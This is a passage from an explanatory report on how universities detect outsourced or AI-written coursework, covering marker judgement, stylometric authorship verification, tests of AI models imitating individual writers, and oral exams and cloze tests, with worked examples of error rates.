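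Even so, a marker's judgement is much more informative than a similarity score. In the earlier example, a low score reduced the chance that a submission was outsourced only from 2% to 1.96%. If a trained marker reads the work and sees nothing suspicious, the chance falls from 2% to about 0.4%. A flag in the 5% example makes outsourcing five times as likely as before. That is a good reason to question the student, but it is far from the proof that a misconduct finding requires.

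These calculations assume that markers would be as accurate in ordinary marking as they were in the experiment. The markers knew they were looking for bought work, and may have flagged more freely than they would with real students' marks at stake. The genuine assignments came from volunteers, who may have been stronger students than average, and weak honest work is probably the easiest to mistake for bought work. On the other hand, the researchers had to assume that the volunteers had written their own assignments, and if a few had not, some of the apparent false alarms were correct.

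### What markers notice

Dawson and Sutherland-Smith chose not to publish their own views on what gave the bought assignments away, because the markers' lists differed more than they agreed across subjects, there was little evidence for any particular clue, and essay mills could have used the information to improve their products. However, *CRADLE suggests... How to detect contract cheating*, a one-page guide for teaching staff by Sutherland-Smith, Dawson and Dullaghan (2018), describes some general patterns.

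According to the guide, bought assignments often left out the main theorists taught on the course. When one task asked for psychological theories of development, the essay mills used medical ones. Tables, figures and reflections (where students discuss their own learning) were often missing, and the reflections that did appear were especially poor. The essay mills were also bad at following instructions. The guide advises markers to rely on their knowledge of the subject, because knowing about contract cheating is not enough.

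Ann Rogerson, who teaches business at the University of Wollongong, describes similar faults in postgraduate coursework in *Detecting contract cheating in essay and report submissions* (2017). She found bland text that did not address the question, misused terms, and theories credited to the wrong people. She recorded irregularities on a standard form while marking and then discussed them with the students, some of whom admitted to cheating.

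The references were often the most revealing part. An assignment on "power distance", a concept from the study of national cultures, cited a paper about electrical power. A student from South East Asia submitted an essay with four references in Polish, because the writer who sold it was in Poland and the student had not checked it. Rogerson also found false references that combined details from several kinds of source, which she calls bibliographic mash-ups. One cited an author named "H. Tribune", apparently from the Herald Tribune newspaper, in a journal that did not exist.

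Most of these faults concern the substance of the work or its fit to the task, which a similarity score doesn't measure. References are a partial exception. Rogerson notes that a good list of journal articles will normally match the same entries in other documents, which can bring the score to 20–30% or more. A score of zero may therefore mean that the references are invented or that someone has tampered with the file. This check works only if the university includes reference lists in the score, which some of her colleagues preferred not to do.

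Rogerson's students confirmed some of her suspicions, which makes her examples more convincing than unconfirmed suspicions would be. But she could follow up only what she had noticed, so her experience does not show how much bought work is free of misread questions and incorrect references, faults that also appear in honest students' work.

Rogerson describes one such false lead. A student who had done badly in a first assignment submitted a second in much better English. The student's spouse, a native speaker, had edited it, and a few questions showed that the student understood the material very well. Rogerson also recommends comparing irregularities across the whole class before speaking to anyone, because an irregularity that appears in many submissions may result from a badly written assignment brief.

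### AI-written answers in real exams

Many of these clues exist because essay mills do poor work. CRADLE's researchers described the overall quality of the assignments they bought as very low. Within months of ChatGPT's release, AI models were producing better work. Advance HE's *Assessment practices and student behaviours surrounding Generative AI* describes a blind marking exercise with 90 computing scripts. Every ChatGPT script for an undergraduate module passed, and all those for the introductory module scored above 85%.

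Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, tested whether markers would notice AI-written exam answers under normal conditions. In the summer of 2023 they used accounts for 33 invented students to submit 63 almost unedited pieces of work by GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The submissions were for online exams in five psychology modules at the University of Reading, which real students also took at home. The AI submissions made up about 5% of the total, and the markers did not know about the experiment.

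The markers flagged four of the 63 AI submissions, or 6%, for any kind of poor practice or misconduct, and two of those flags mentioned AI. On average, the AI submissions scored just over half a degree classification higher than the students' own work. They did worse than the students in the one final-year module, but it had only three AI submissions.

These markers had more warning than Lines's graders. The department's guidance told them to look for answers that seemed "too good to be true", covered mainly material from outside the module, or cited sources that did not support the point. ChatGPT was in the news every day, and almost all the markers said afterwards that they had known about the threat. They still missed nearly all of the AI work. The experiment can't measure specificity, because some of the 1,134 real submissions may also have contained AI text.

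The Reading guidance told markers to be wary of work that was too good, but the clues from bought essays mostly concern work that is too weak. A marker who used both could suspect honest students at the top and bottom of the class.

### Looking for AI

In 2024 the Open University, which teaches mainly at a distance, tested whether markers would do better if they knew to look for AI and had some training. eSTEeM's *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments* reports that the team chose 59 questions of 17 types, from essays to role play. For each question, a marker graded eight scripts, said which ones seemed to be AI-written and why, took a short online course, and then graded eight more. Each batch contained five student scripts and three AI scripts, but the markers did not know how many there were of each.

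The course considerably improved markers' detection of AI scripts but also caused a large rise in false alarms. Markers told the researchers that they had begun to see the hallmarks of AI everywhere, including in students' work. Looking for these hallmarks also added substantially to their workload. NCFE, the education charity that funded the study, reports in *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University* that the same hallmarks appeared in genuine scripts, particularly those of weaker students.

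At Deakin, by contrast, training had not increased false alarms. This may be because the Deakin markers practised on assignments from their own course and learned immediately when they had accused an honest student, whereas the Open University course taught general features of AI writing. But the texts also differed, and AI scripts may be harder than bought work to tell apart from student work.

Knowing the course seems to help with AI text as well. Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, gave four pairs of business lecturers 21 scripts each. Nine were students' own work, nine were versions of those scripts that the researchers had altered with ChatGPT, and three were written entirely by ChatGPT. After agreeing on marks, each pair guessed which scripts involved AI. The best pair got 18 right and the worst got 7. A pair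 that answered "AI" every time would have got 12 right.

One member of the best pair led two of the modules and had taught both to small classes of about 20. The pair said human writers make characteristic mistakes, while the AI text was "too perfect". A member of the worst pair looked for AI at first but gave up. Kofinas and colleagues also found that suspicion affected how the lecturers marked, so asking markers to watch for AI may distort the grades of students who haven't used it.

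Results from other fields are mostly no better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can recognise AI-generated text, images and voices. In those that used essays, academic manuscripts or application statements, average accuracy was 58%, while guessing would score about 50%. Sixty trainee teachers judging school essays scored 49.9%. Sixty-three university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. If 30% of submissions were AI-written, readers as accurate as these lecturers would be correct in about 40% of the cases they flagged, compared with 73% for Deakin's trained markers at the same base rate.

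Ramos counts only two of 24 results on text as clearly better than chance, and neither involved academic writing. That count is too low, because he based the margins of error on the number of readers and ignored how many texts each had judged. Two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy programme were right 97% and 99% of the time, but his method could not count their result as clearly better than chance because there were only two of them.

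Some people are very good at recognising AI-generated text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which five people who regularly used language models for writing judged 300 non-fiction articles. Their majority vote misclassified only one, despite attempts to disguise the AI text. Short training achieves much less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which it raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, an early model, to only about 55%. The five experts judged text from 2024 models, which AI companies have since replaced, and few universities could have five such people read every essay. But a university could ask a few experienced readers to review work that a marker has already questioned.

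### Which clues remain

Some of the old clues still help, though less than they did. The Open University's AI scripts often failed to use the module's own materials, according to FE News' *How generative AI could improve rather than threaten assessment*, which two members of the team wrote with a colleague from NCFE. Those materials were behind a paywall, which the writers say protects them only "for now". A student on the course could give them to a chatbot. One marker also noticed that AI tended to present both sides of an argument without reaching a conclusion, whereas students failed to argue convincingly throughout.

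Missing sections and ignored instructions are probably less useful signs than they were, since AI scripts passed on 58 of the 59 questions. The exception was a role-play task in which students had to apply tools from the module to a client's problem. Its marking guidance was specific, and the marker applied it strictly. AI scripts also did relatively poorly on reflections on work practice that required evidence of particular examples. Their answers were superficial, though they could still pass. Kofinas and colleagues found that realistic, work-related tasks made AI no easier to detect, but they tested only six assignments.

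The Open University's *Generative AI and Assessment toolkit v2* (2026) tells staff that no assessment is "AI-proof" and that they should assume students have access to powerful tools. It advises them to design tasks that test reasoning and judgement instead of trying to detect AI. The 2024 team had also recommended first offering study skills help to students whose scripts show the hallmarks of AI, whether the cause is AI or weak writing. Markers can still deduct marks for a missing conclusion or a misapplied theory without deciding who wrote the script.

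## Comparing a submission with the student's earlier writing

A marker who remembers a student's earlier essays may notice that a new one reads differently. Authorship verification measures such differences by comparing a questioned text with texts by a known author, to judge whether the same person wrote them all. It relies on stylometry, the measurement of writing habits, which scholars first used on disputed historical and literary works. *Detection of Online Contract Cheating Through Stylometry* (Ison, 2020) gives the example of the Federalist Papers, anonymous political essays from the 1780s. Alexander Hamilton never wrote "whilst" and James Madison never wrote "while", which helped researchers tell their essays apart. Few writers differ so clearly, so most methods add up small differences across many words.

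### From common words to a distance

The best-known method is Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows published in 2002. It counts only the most common words, usually between 50 and 500 of them, according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026). Words such as "the" and "of" carry little meaning, and writers use them without thinking, so their frequencies should depend more on the writer than on the subject.

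The raw frequencies are not directly comparable, because "the" is far more common than "but" and varies by larger amounts. Delta therefore converts each frequency into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average for a whole collection of texts. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, give the formula for two texts and n words:

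$$\Delta = \frac{|a_1 - b_1| + |a_2 - b_2| + \cdots + |a_n - b_n|}{n} \qquad \qquad z = \frac{p - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here a and b are a word's z-scores in the first and second texts. In the z-score formula, p is the word's frequency in the text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its frequency across the collection. Delta is the average of the gaps between the two texts' z-scores, ignoring their signs. The example below uses only three words.

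| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Student's earlier essays | Submission | Gap in z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 56 | 64 | 1.0 |
| of | 30 | 5 | 25 | 35 | 2.0 |
| but | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 |

*Invented frequencies per 1,000 words, for illustration.*

For "of", the student's earlier essays are one standard deviation below the average and the submission is one above it, a gap of 2. Delta is the mean of the three gaps, (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2.0. Although its raw frequency differs least, "but" contributes most because writers in this collection vary little in how often they use it. Pronin and Kazartsev recommend breaking Delta down word by word like this so that a reader can check which words produced the result.

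A Delta of 2.0 means little on its own. Literary scholars usually calculate Delta for several candidate authors and choose the one with the smallest value, as *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) does after removing pronouns and words that occur in too few of the texts. A university needs a yes or no answer about one student, and it can't list the other candidates because anyone could have written a bought essay.

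### Deciding how close is close enough

The impostors method tests whether a student wrote a text by comparing it with the student's known writing and with texts by other authors, called "impostors". *Determining if two documents are written by the same author* (Koppel and Winter, 2014) introduced the method, and there are now several versions. The program picks some features at random, such as half of the common words, and checks whether the questioned text is closer to the student's writing than to the impostors. It repeats this many times with new random selections. If the student's writing is consistently closest, the program attributes the questioned text to the student.

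The repetition guards against a match that depends on a few words, and the impostors guard against one that arises simply because, say, both texts are history essays. Computational Stylistics' *Authorship verification with the package ‘stylo’* explains that the method tests whether two documents are significantly more similar to each other than to other documents. According to *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* (2017), it works well only if the impostors match the questioned text in genre and topic, and such impostors can be hard to find. A university can use the essays that classmates wrote for the same assignment.

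Newer methods let a neural network learn which features matter. The network converts each text into an embedding, as systems that match by meaning do, but developers train it on many pairs of texts so that those by the same author get similar embeddings and those by different authors get dissimilar ones. LUAR, a widely used model of this kind, learned from Reddit posts. Because people tend to return to the same subjects, such a network can learn to recognise topics instead of style. To discourage this, the developers of another model, CISR, used pairs of texts by the same author on different topics, as *STEB* (2026) describes. Separating style from topic completely may be impossible, according to *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023).

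Comparing two texts by their embeddings requires a threshold distance, below which they count as the work of one person. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) set one for Amazon product reviews of about 700 words. They paired two reviews from each of 2,144 people and made another 2,144 pairs from different authors. Each person's two reviews covered different product categories, so a shared topic could not easily reveal that they had the same author. With LUAR's embeddings, the average distance was 0.197 for same-author pairs and 0.371 for different-author pairs, and the threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265.

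The two groups overlap, so any threshold will misclassify some pairs. Researchers often summarise the overlap with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen different-author pair has a larger distance than a randomly chosen same-author pair. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a method that always ranks the pairs correctly. Gupta and Ishihara's AUC was 0.96.

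An AUC of 0.96 can correspond to an accuracy well below 96%. If the distances in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold misclassifies about 11% of the pairs in each group. If 2% of submissions were outsourced, a check with those error rates would be right about roughly one in seven of the submissions it flagged.

A university would also have to set its own threshold using coursework, rather than adopt 0.265. Gupta and Ishihara tried six embedding models on the same reviews, and the best threshold ranged from 0.12 to 0.40 depending on the model. Zeng and Nini (2026) point out in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* that LUAR's performance also drops considerably on kinds of text that differ from its training data.

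### Tests on academic writing

Ison wanted to know whether teachers could use free software for this purpose. He took extracts of about 500 words from articles in an aviation journal, some by one known author and the rest by others, and ran them through three programs. Average accuracy ranged from 33% for Signature, the simplest program, to 88.9% for JStylo with its better statistical method.

The extracts came from published articles, not student essays, and there was only one known author. In most of the tests, the program had to recognise extracts by other people, so the results are little evidence of how often it would flag the author's own work. When Ison compared one document with another, the third program, JGAAP, got at most 25% right until he changed the settings, which raised its accuracy to 87.5%. He could tell that the new settings were better because he knew who had written each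 extract. A panel investigating a student doesn't know who wrote the work, so it can't check its settings this way.

In the largest test, *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019), Stavngaard, Sørensen and colleagues used 131,095 real Danish school essays by 10,095 students, obtained from the company behind Denmark's main learning management system. They trained a neural network that reads two essays character by character, converts each into a list of numbers and estimates from the difference between the lists whether the same student wrote both. To judge a new essay, the system compares it with each of the student's earlier essays and combines the results.

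The team tested the system on 3,688 students who were not in the training data. For each student, it judged the student's most recent essay and a random essay by someone else. It got 87.5% of these decisions right, with an AUC of 0.947, and caught 89.6% of the essays by other students.

The team also reports a "false accusation rate" of 14.1%, which is the share of accusations that were false in a test where half of the essays were by someone else. Far fewer real submissions are outsourced, so the share of false accusations would be much higher in a school. The published figures imply that the system flagged about 15% of students' own essays, which can be used to estimate the share of false accusations at a more realistic rate of outsourcing.

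| Method | Essays by others flagged | Students' own essays flagged | Predictive value if 2% are outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrows's Delta | 81% | 45% | 4% |
| Separate classifier for each student | 69% | 25% | 5% |
| Neural network | 90% | 15% | 11% |
| Neural network, stricter setting | 83% | 10% | 15% |

*Danish school essays. The last two columns are calculated from the rates that Stavngaard and colleagues published.*

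Delta did badly here partly because the team had to adapt it. They gave it the student and three randomly chosen classmates or strangers as possible authors, and flagged the essay if it was closest to the writing of one of the others. The neural network did much better, but even at the stricter setting, about 85% of the essays it flagged would be honest students' work. Stavngaard and colleagues say that it should serve only as a warning to the teacher, who should always make the decision.

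Some of the accusations counted as false may have been correct. The team had to assume that every student had written their own essays, which they call "undoubtedly false". If the system flagged an essay that a student had secretly bought, the team counted that as a false accusation. Undetected bought essays also make it hard to run a realistic test. If 2% of the essays are secretly bought and the researchers replace another 2% with essays by other students, a perfect system would flag both groups, and about half of its accusations would look false.

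Results may also be worse in practice. The essays by "someone else" came from random students, who had probably often written about other subjects for other teachers. A ghostwriter follows the student's own assignment, so a bought essay may resemble the student's earlier coursework more closely than a random essay does.

*Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?* (Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method so that teachers can see the reasons for its decisions. The method measures short sequences of characters, common words and grammatical patterns, and gives each feature a weight. The team tested it on 540 comparisons involving 506 students. The AUC was 0.68 on essays by Swedish students of English, 0.79 on short answers by students at the University of Melbourne and 0.83 on reports by software engineering students there. The last two sets came from only 46 and 20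 students, so those results are imprecise.

Inspecting the weights revealed a mistake. One of the most influential features for the Swedish students' essays was the letter sequence "nur", which the team linked to words such as "nursing" and to an essay about a poem with a nurse in it. The method had treated the subject of an essay as a habit of the writer. A network such as LUAR could make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

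### Adding software to a marker's judgement

These studies tested software alone, but a university would normally give the software's results to a marker. Turnitin developed a product for this, Authorship Investigate, which compares a submission with the student's previous work. Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen (2019), in *Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?*, tested an early version with 24 experienced markers from five courses. Each marker judged 20 assignments, six of them bought, and could revise each judgement after reading the software's report. The software had seven earlier assignments by each student for comparison, according to Times Higher Education's *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software* (2019). It compared features such as sentence length and complexity, and warned when the new assignment fell outside the student's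 usual range.

The markers caught 48% of the bought work before they saw the reports and 59% afterwards, with no significant change in false alarms. Each of the 24 markers assessed six bought assignments, so the increase amounts to about 16 more correct decisions out of 144. The reports may not account for all of the improvement, because the trial had no group of markers who took a second look without them. Turnitin funded the trial and employed Ricksen, but the company and the researchers had agreed beforehand to publish the results whatever they were.

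The gain was less than half the 24-percentage-point gain that followed the Deakin workshop. Dawson told Times Higher Education that he still found it "very exciting", because three hours of training with similar bought assignments is not always practical and later versions of the software were likely to be better. He also hoped a report would give markers the confidence to take a case to a committee. Irene Glendinning, who worked on student experience at Coventry University, was disappointed that the improvement was not larger.

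Coventry later used the product itself. Its staff guidance, the Office of Teaching and Learning's *Turnitin Authorship* (2023), warns that the software "does not detect, can recommend investigation" and that it produces false positives and false negatives. About 25 staff had active licences. The guidance tells staff to use the report to prepare questions for the student, which is reasonable for evidence of this strength.

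### When an honest student's style changes

All of these methods assume that one person's texts resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. That is true on average, but not of everyone. Gupta and Ishihara found that some reviewers' reviews differed from each other as much as reviews by different people, and they excluded such reviewers from the later part of their study. A university would have to include students like these, and a strict threshold would repeatedly flag their honest work.

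Students' writing also changes as they learn. The Danish system worked best when it gave recent essays more weight, so that one written this month counted 3.3 times as much as one from a year ago. Preliminary experiments by the same team showed that essays written close together in time were more alike. A degree student may also switch genres, writing a reflective journal in one term and a laboratory report in the next. A new student has no earlier work to compare.

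Learning a language could make these problems worse. Oliveira and colleagues got their lowest AUC on the Swedish students' essays, and the best of the 13 entries in the original competition on these essays reached only 0.72. The tasks and the amount of writing also differed from Melbourne's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language. But a student whose English improves quickly will drop old writing habits, and software may flag the progress as a change of author.

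Editing has a similar effect. A style comparison would probably have strengthened the suspicion against Rogerson's student, whose spouse had edited the essay. Such a comparison detects that the wording has changed, but not whether a proofreader, a grammar tool or a ghostwriter changed it, and many courses allow the first two. Students who have improved or sought help are therefore the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

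Short texts make every comparison less reliable. If the submission in the Delta example is 1,000 words long, it contains the word "but" only twice. Two more uses would cut Delta from 2.0 to 1.3, and a student could easily add them while revising a paragraph. *PersonalBench* (2026) measures the effect with LUAR on blog posts. The AUC was 0.76 for single posts and 0.96 for five posts combined. A university can combine a student's earlier essays in the same way, but it usually has only one submission to check.

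### Earlier work that someone else wrote

Authorship verification can establish at most that two texts have the same author, not that the author is the student. If a student has bought every essay from the same writer, the software will correctly attribute a new one to the author of the earlier ones, and the result will falsely reassure the university. Thomas Lancaster told Times Higher Education in 2019 that essay mills already knew about this weakness.

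The problem could be common among the students universities most want to catch, such as Clarke and Lancaster's repeat customers and the people who, according to Dawson, outsource an entire degree. If the earlier essays came from several writers, the student's apparent style would be a mixture, and almost anything might fall within its range. A student who bought essays in the first year and then started writing their own could also be flagged for the honest work.

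AI may contaminate earlier work on a larger scale, because any essay written since late 2022 could include chatbot text. Gupta and Ishihara found that the reviews by each AI model they tested tended to cluster together, apart from those by most other models. A student who has always relied on one model might therefore look consistent too.

To be certain who wrote the earlier sample, a university could use one that the student wrote under supervision. Ison suggests that a single piece from a controlled setting may be the only reliable evidence a university has. But a supervised sample is likely to be short, and students write differently under time pressure than they do over several weeks with books and a spellchecker, so the university would be comparing two different kinds of writing.

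### Whether AI can imitate a student

People tried to imitate other writers long before AI existed. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell his writing from hers because he put the semicolons in different grammatical positions.

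Zeng and Nini tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could do better. They gave it samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. Their instructions ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on the best. They then tested the results with six verification methods, including LUAR and a version of the impostors method. Each method produced a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the evidence if the person wrote the text with its probability if someone else did.

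The methods rejected most of the imitations, and the elaborate instructions worked no better overall than the simple ones. Emails were the hardest to judge and tweets the easiest. LUAR and STAR, a similar model, rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating, who repeated their favourite words and phrases. Zeng and Nini suspect that the two models were partly responding to general signs of machine writing, not only to the absence of the person's own habits.

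*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six AI models could imitate individual writers. For each of 400 authors, the models were given five writing samples and a summary of another text by that author, and were asked to write that text. A verification model then compared each imitation with the original. It classified about 95 to 97% of the imitated news articles and emails as the author's work, compared with 50 to 66% of the Reddit posts and 17 to 21% of the blog posts.

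The high figures mostly reflect the content. When four of the models received the summary but no samples of the author's writing, the verification model still accepted 93 to 94% of the news articles and 85 to 86% of the emails. The models could not have imitated a style they had never seen, so the verifier must have been responding largely to shared subject matter and format. For blog posts, the samples roughly doubled the acceptance rate, which was only 8 to 10% without them. In Zeng and Nini's experiment, the content came from another person, and for three of the six methods they also masked words that reveal the topic.

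This matters for coursework because a chatbot that answers the set question will produce the same kind of content as the student's other work on the course. A verifier that relies on topic could accept the answer for that reason alone. Oliveira and colleagues' method rejected 61% of GPT-4's answers to the Melbourne short questions and 79% of its software engineering reports, and accepted the rest as the student's own. When they told GPT-4 to imitate a particular student, the rejection rates rose to 74% and 80%.

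Gupta and Ishihara tested newer models, from late 2025. They chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles and gave six models three reviews by each reviewer, totaling about 2,100 words. The models then had to write a review in that reviewer's style about a different category of product. An imitation counted as successful if it came within 0.265 of the originals. Every pair of reviews by the same reviewer in this group also met that threshold.

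| Model | Average distance from the author's reviews | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.435 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |

*Results from Gupta and Ishihara. Real reviews by different people were 0.371 apart on average.*

Five of the six models wrote reviews that were at least as far from the author's writing as another person's would typically be. Google's Gemini 3 Pro appeared to come closer, but Gupta and Ishihara found that its reviews contained hundreds of sentences copied exactly from the author's samples, 743 with one set of instructions and 690 with another. They found 58 such matches when they compared the authors' own reviews with each other. One set of instructions expressly forbade copying, but this made little difference.

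The copied sentences brought the new review closer to the old ones without real imitation of style. Text matching would easily find such sentences if the collection it searched included the student's earlier essays. Gupta and Ishihara conclude that anyone who measures imitation with embeddings should also check for copied text. The same check would be useful to universities, since a submission that matches a student's earlier style too closely may contain text copied from the earlier work.

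They also found that most of the models imitated an author's reviews more closely when those reviews were more consistent. Verification also depends on consistent writing, so the students whose work is easiest to verify may also be the easiest to imitate.

These results apply to imitation with simple instructions and a few samples. More deliberate imitation has sometimes succeeded against verification methods. AI companies have also released stronger models since these experiments, and Gupta and Ishihara recommend repeating such tests regularly.

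Even when verification correctly rejects an AI-written essay, it shows only that the text differs from the student's earlier writing. An essay by a hired writer would give the same result, and so might the student's own draft if a grammar tool had rewritten half its sentences.

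## Questioning students about their work

The writer of an essay knows things that the essay leaves out, such as why it starts where it does, which explanations were tried and dropped, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. A student who bought the essay has only the text. In an interactive check, an examiner questions the claimed author, orally or in writing, to look for this knowledge. The check needs no earlier writing for comparison, and it works the same way whether a friend, a company or a chatbot produced the text.

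A student who bought an essay can memorize it, but will find it harder to prepare for a question about something the essay doesn't mention, especially a follow-up to their last answer. A good answer shows understanding but doesn't prove authorship, because someone who knows the subject can often think of a good reason for a choice that somebody else made.

### From interviews to missing words

An investigative interview takes place after something has raised suspicion, as in Rogerson's meetings with her business students. The interviewer has only a few students to see and can ask about specific oddities, such as references in a language the student does not read. But those students know they are under suspicion and may have handed in the work months earlier.

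A routine viva doesn't single anyone out, because every student takes one. *Use of Oral Exams* (Brown and Jayakumar, 2026) describes a programming course for 53 materials engineering students at Ohio State University. Students had a week to solve three problems at home and could use AI tools. Each then spent about eight minutes with an examiner, who picked one problem at random. The student had to explain it in simple terms, say how they knew the result was reasonable, and change the code on the spot, for example by rerunning a statistical test at a different confidence level. Students knew the general form of the questions two weeks ahead, but not which problem or change would come up.

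Routine vivas take a lot of staff time. Gecker (2026) reports in *‘You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam’* that Chris Schaffer and his teaching assistants at Cornell University question each of his 70 biomedical engineering students for 20 minutes after a problem set. One round takes more than 23 hours in total. They make up some of that time by no longer grading the written answers.

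Quizzes require no time from an examiner. Auth+, a commercial program, generates them from the student's submission. In *How well do students know their writing?*, Quesnel and Stoesz (2025) studied a version that asked students to pick out their own sentences from among their classmates', tell their original sentences from altered ones, and fill in missing words.

A cloze test asks people to fill in words removed from a text. Wilson Taylor introduced it in 1953 to measure readability, and by 1982 researchers had tried it on students who had plagiarised. The early tests removed every fifth word, and readers could guess many of the words from the context. In *Authorship Verification Using Cloze Test with Large Language Models*, Foltýnek, Kancko and Rychlý (2025) use a language model to choose gaps that several words could fill. In "The council rejected the ___ because it cost too much", "plan",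 "scheme", "proposal" and "design" would all make sense. Their program starts with the nouns that the student used most often and keeps those that the model ranks between second and twentieth for the gap. It excludes the top-ranked word because anyone might guess it, and words that fit badly because even the author might not remember them.

### Questions about a bought essay

Suppose a student buys a history essay arguing that better food did more than medicine to reduce tuberculosis deaths in Victorian England. An interviewer asks the student about five things.

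| Question | What a good answer suggests | What a poor answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What does the essay argue? | The student has read it, which a buyer can do in ten minutes | The student has probably not read it, since few authors forget their main argument |
| Why does it begin in 1850? (The essay gives no reason.) | The student knows the evidence, for instance that earlier death records are less reliable | The student never thought about the dates, though an honest student may have taken them from a textbook |
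| Which explanation did you consider and leave out? | The student helped plan the essay, if notes or drafts confirm the answer | The student did not plan it, planned it in a hurry or has forgotten |
| What if deaths had fallen just as fast where diets did not improve? | The student understands the argument well enough to see that this would weaken it | The student cannot follow the reasoning, which is true of some honest students too |
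| Where in this book did you find your main figure? | The student has used the book or prepared carefully | The student has not used the book, or took the reference from somewhere else |

*An invented example.*

If the student summarises the essay well but cannot answer other questions about it, they may have bought it and read it shortly before the interview. They may instead be a weak student who put it together from lecture notes without much thought. The interviewer can ask how they wrote it and look at any notes they kept.

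Another student might explain the dates and deal confidently with the imagined new evidence, but be unable to recall any explanation they discarded or find the figure. This student understands the history, but their answers don't establish whether they wrote the essay. A capable student who was short of time could have bought it, and a student who wrote it could have forgotten these details over the summer.

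### How accurate questioning is

No published study appears to have measured the sensitivity and specificity of vivas or interviews for detecting coursework that students had really outsourced. The closest experiments compare people's answers about their own writing with their answers about someone else's.

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 researchers, mostly PhD students, on a paper of their own and on an unfamiliar one. An AI model wrote eight questions about each paper. Two were multiple-choice questions about facts in the paper. The other six asked researchers to justify a choice the paper did not explain, define a concept it took for granted, or describe a situation in which its method or finding would break down. Participants had 15 minutes per paper, and an automated grader marked their typed answers.

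Participants averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on unfamiliar ones. The AUC was 0.90 (guessing gives 0.5). The multiple-choice questions alone had an AUC of only 0.595, because participants could search the paper for the answers. Without those questions, the AUC rose to 0.934. This supports the idea that questions about reasons and consequences reveal more than questions about facts in the text, although the questions also differed in format.

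Payan and colleagues put the test's best false-positive rate at around 20%, so it would wrongly flag about one in five people who wrote their own work. If 2% of submissions were outsourced, only about 9% of its flags would be correct, even if it caught every outsourced submission.

Participants also had little reason to prepare. They received the unfamiliar paper the day before and did not know exactly what the test was for, whereas a student who has bought an essay would want to protect their mark. One participant prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6 on the unfamiliar paper, close to the 53.1 they scored on their own paper. Another asked an AI system to explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored 1.3 on it.

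A student who buys an essay has usually taken the course it was written for. Participants did not do significantly better on unfamiliar papers from their own field than on papers from other fields, which Payan and colleagues take as a sign that the test measures more than field knowledge. But the groups had only 16 and 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

The results for Auth+ are weaker. Quesnel and Stoesz studied a 2022 computer science class at the University of Manitoba in Canada, where students took a quiz of about three minutes on each of three assignments. Of the 51 students, 24 let the researchers use their results. On the quiz about the final paper, nine of the 23 students with scores fell below the pass mark of 75%. Judging by the scores, each quiz probably had six questions, so two mistakes were enough to fail.

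If all 23 had written their own papers, the quiz wrongly flagged 39% of them. Nobody knows whether they had, so Quesnel and Stoesz compared quiz scores with other measures. They found no significant relationship with the students' grades or with 28 possible signs of outsourcing, such as irrelevant citations and odd file properties. With so few students, they could have missed a weak relationship, and the signs are largely unvalidated. Quiz scores did rise significantly with scores on a separate memory test, in which students read a short account of a bank robbery and answered questions about its details. The quiz may therefore have partly measured how well students remember what they read.

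The cloze test did much better in its only trial. Foltýnek and colleagues recruited 23 friends, colleagues and fellow students, who filled in 84% of the missing words in their own documents and 27% in other people's. If p is the chance of getting each word right, the chance of getting exactly k right out of ten is

$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

If students who wrote their own work have an 84% chance of answering each question correctly, and everyone else has a 27% chance, flagging scores of four or less would catch 89% of non-authors and wrongly flag 0.2% of authors. If 2% of submissions were outsourced, about 91% of flags would be correct, a far higher share than with any other method so far.

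But those error rates come from the formula, and a trial with 23 authors is much too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.2%. The formula also gives every author the same 84% chance of getting each word right. An author who could remember only 60% of the words would score four or less about one time in six. Foltýnek and colleagues did not account for how long ago people had written their documents, and they recommend using the test alongside other methods.

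### Exams conducted by AI

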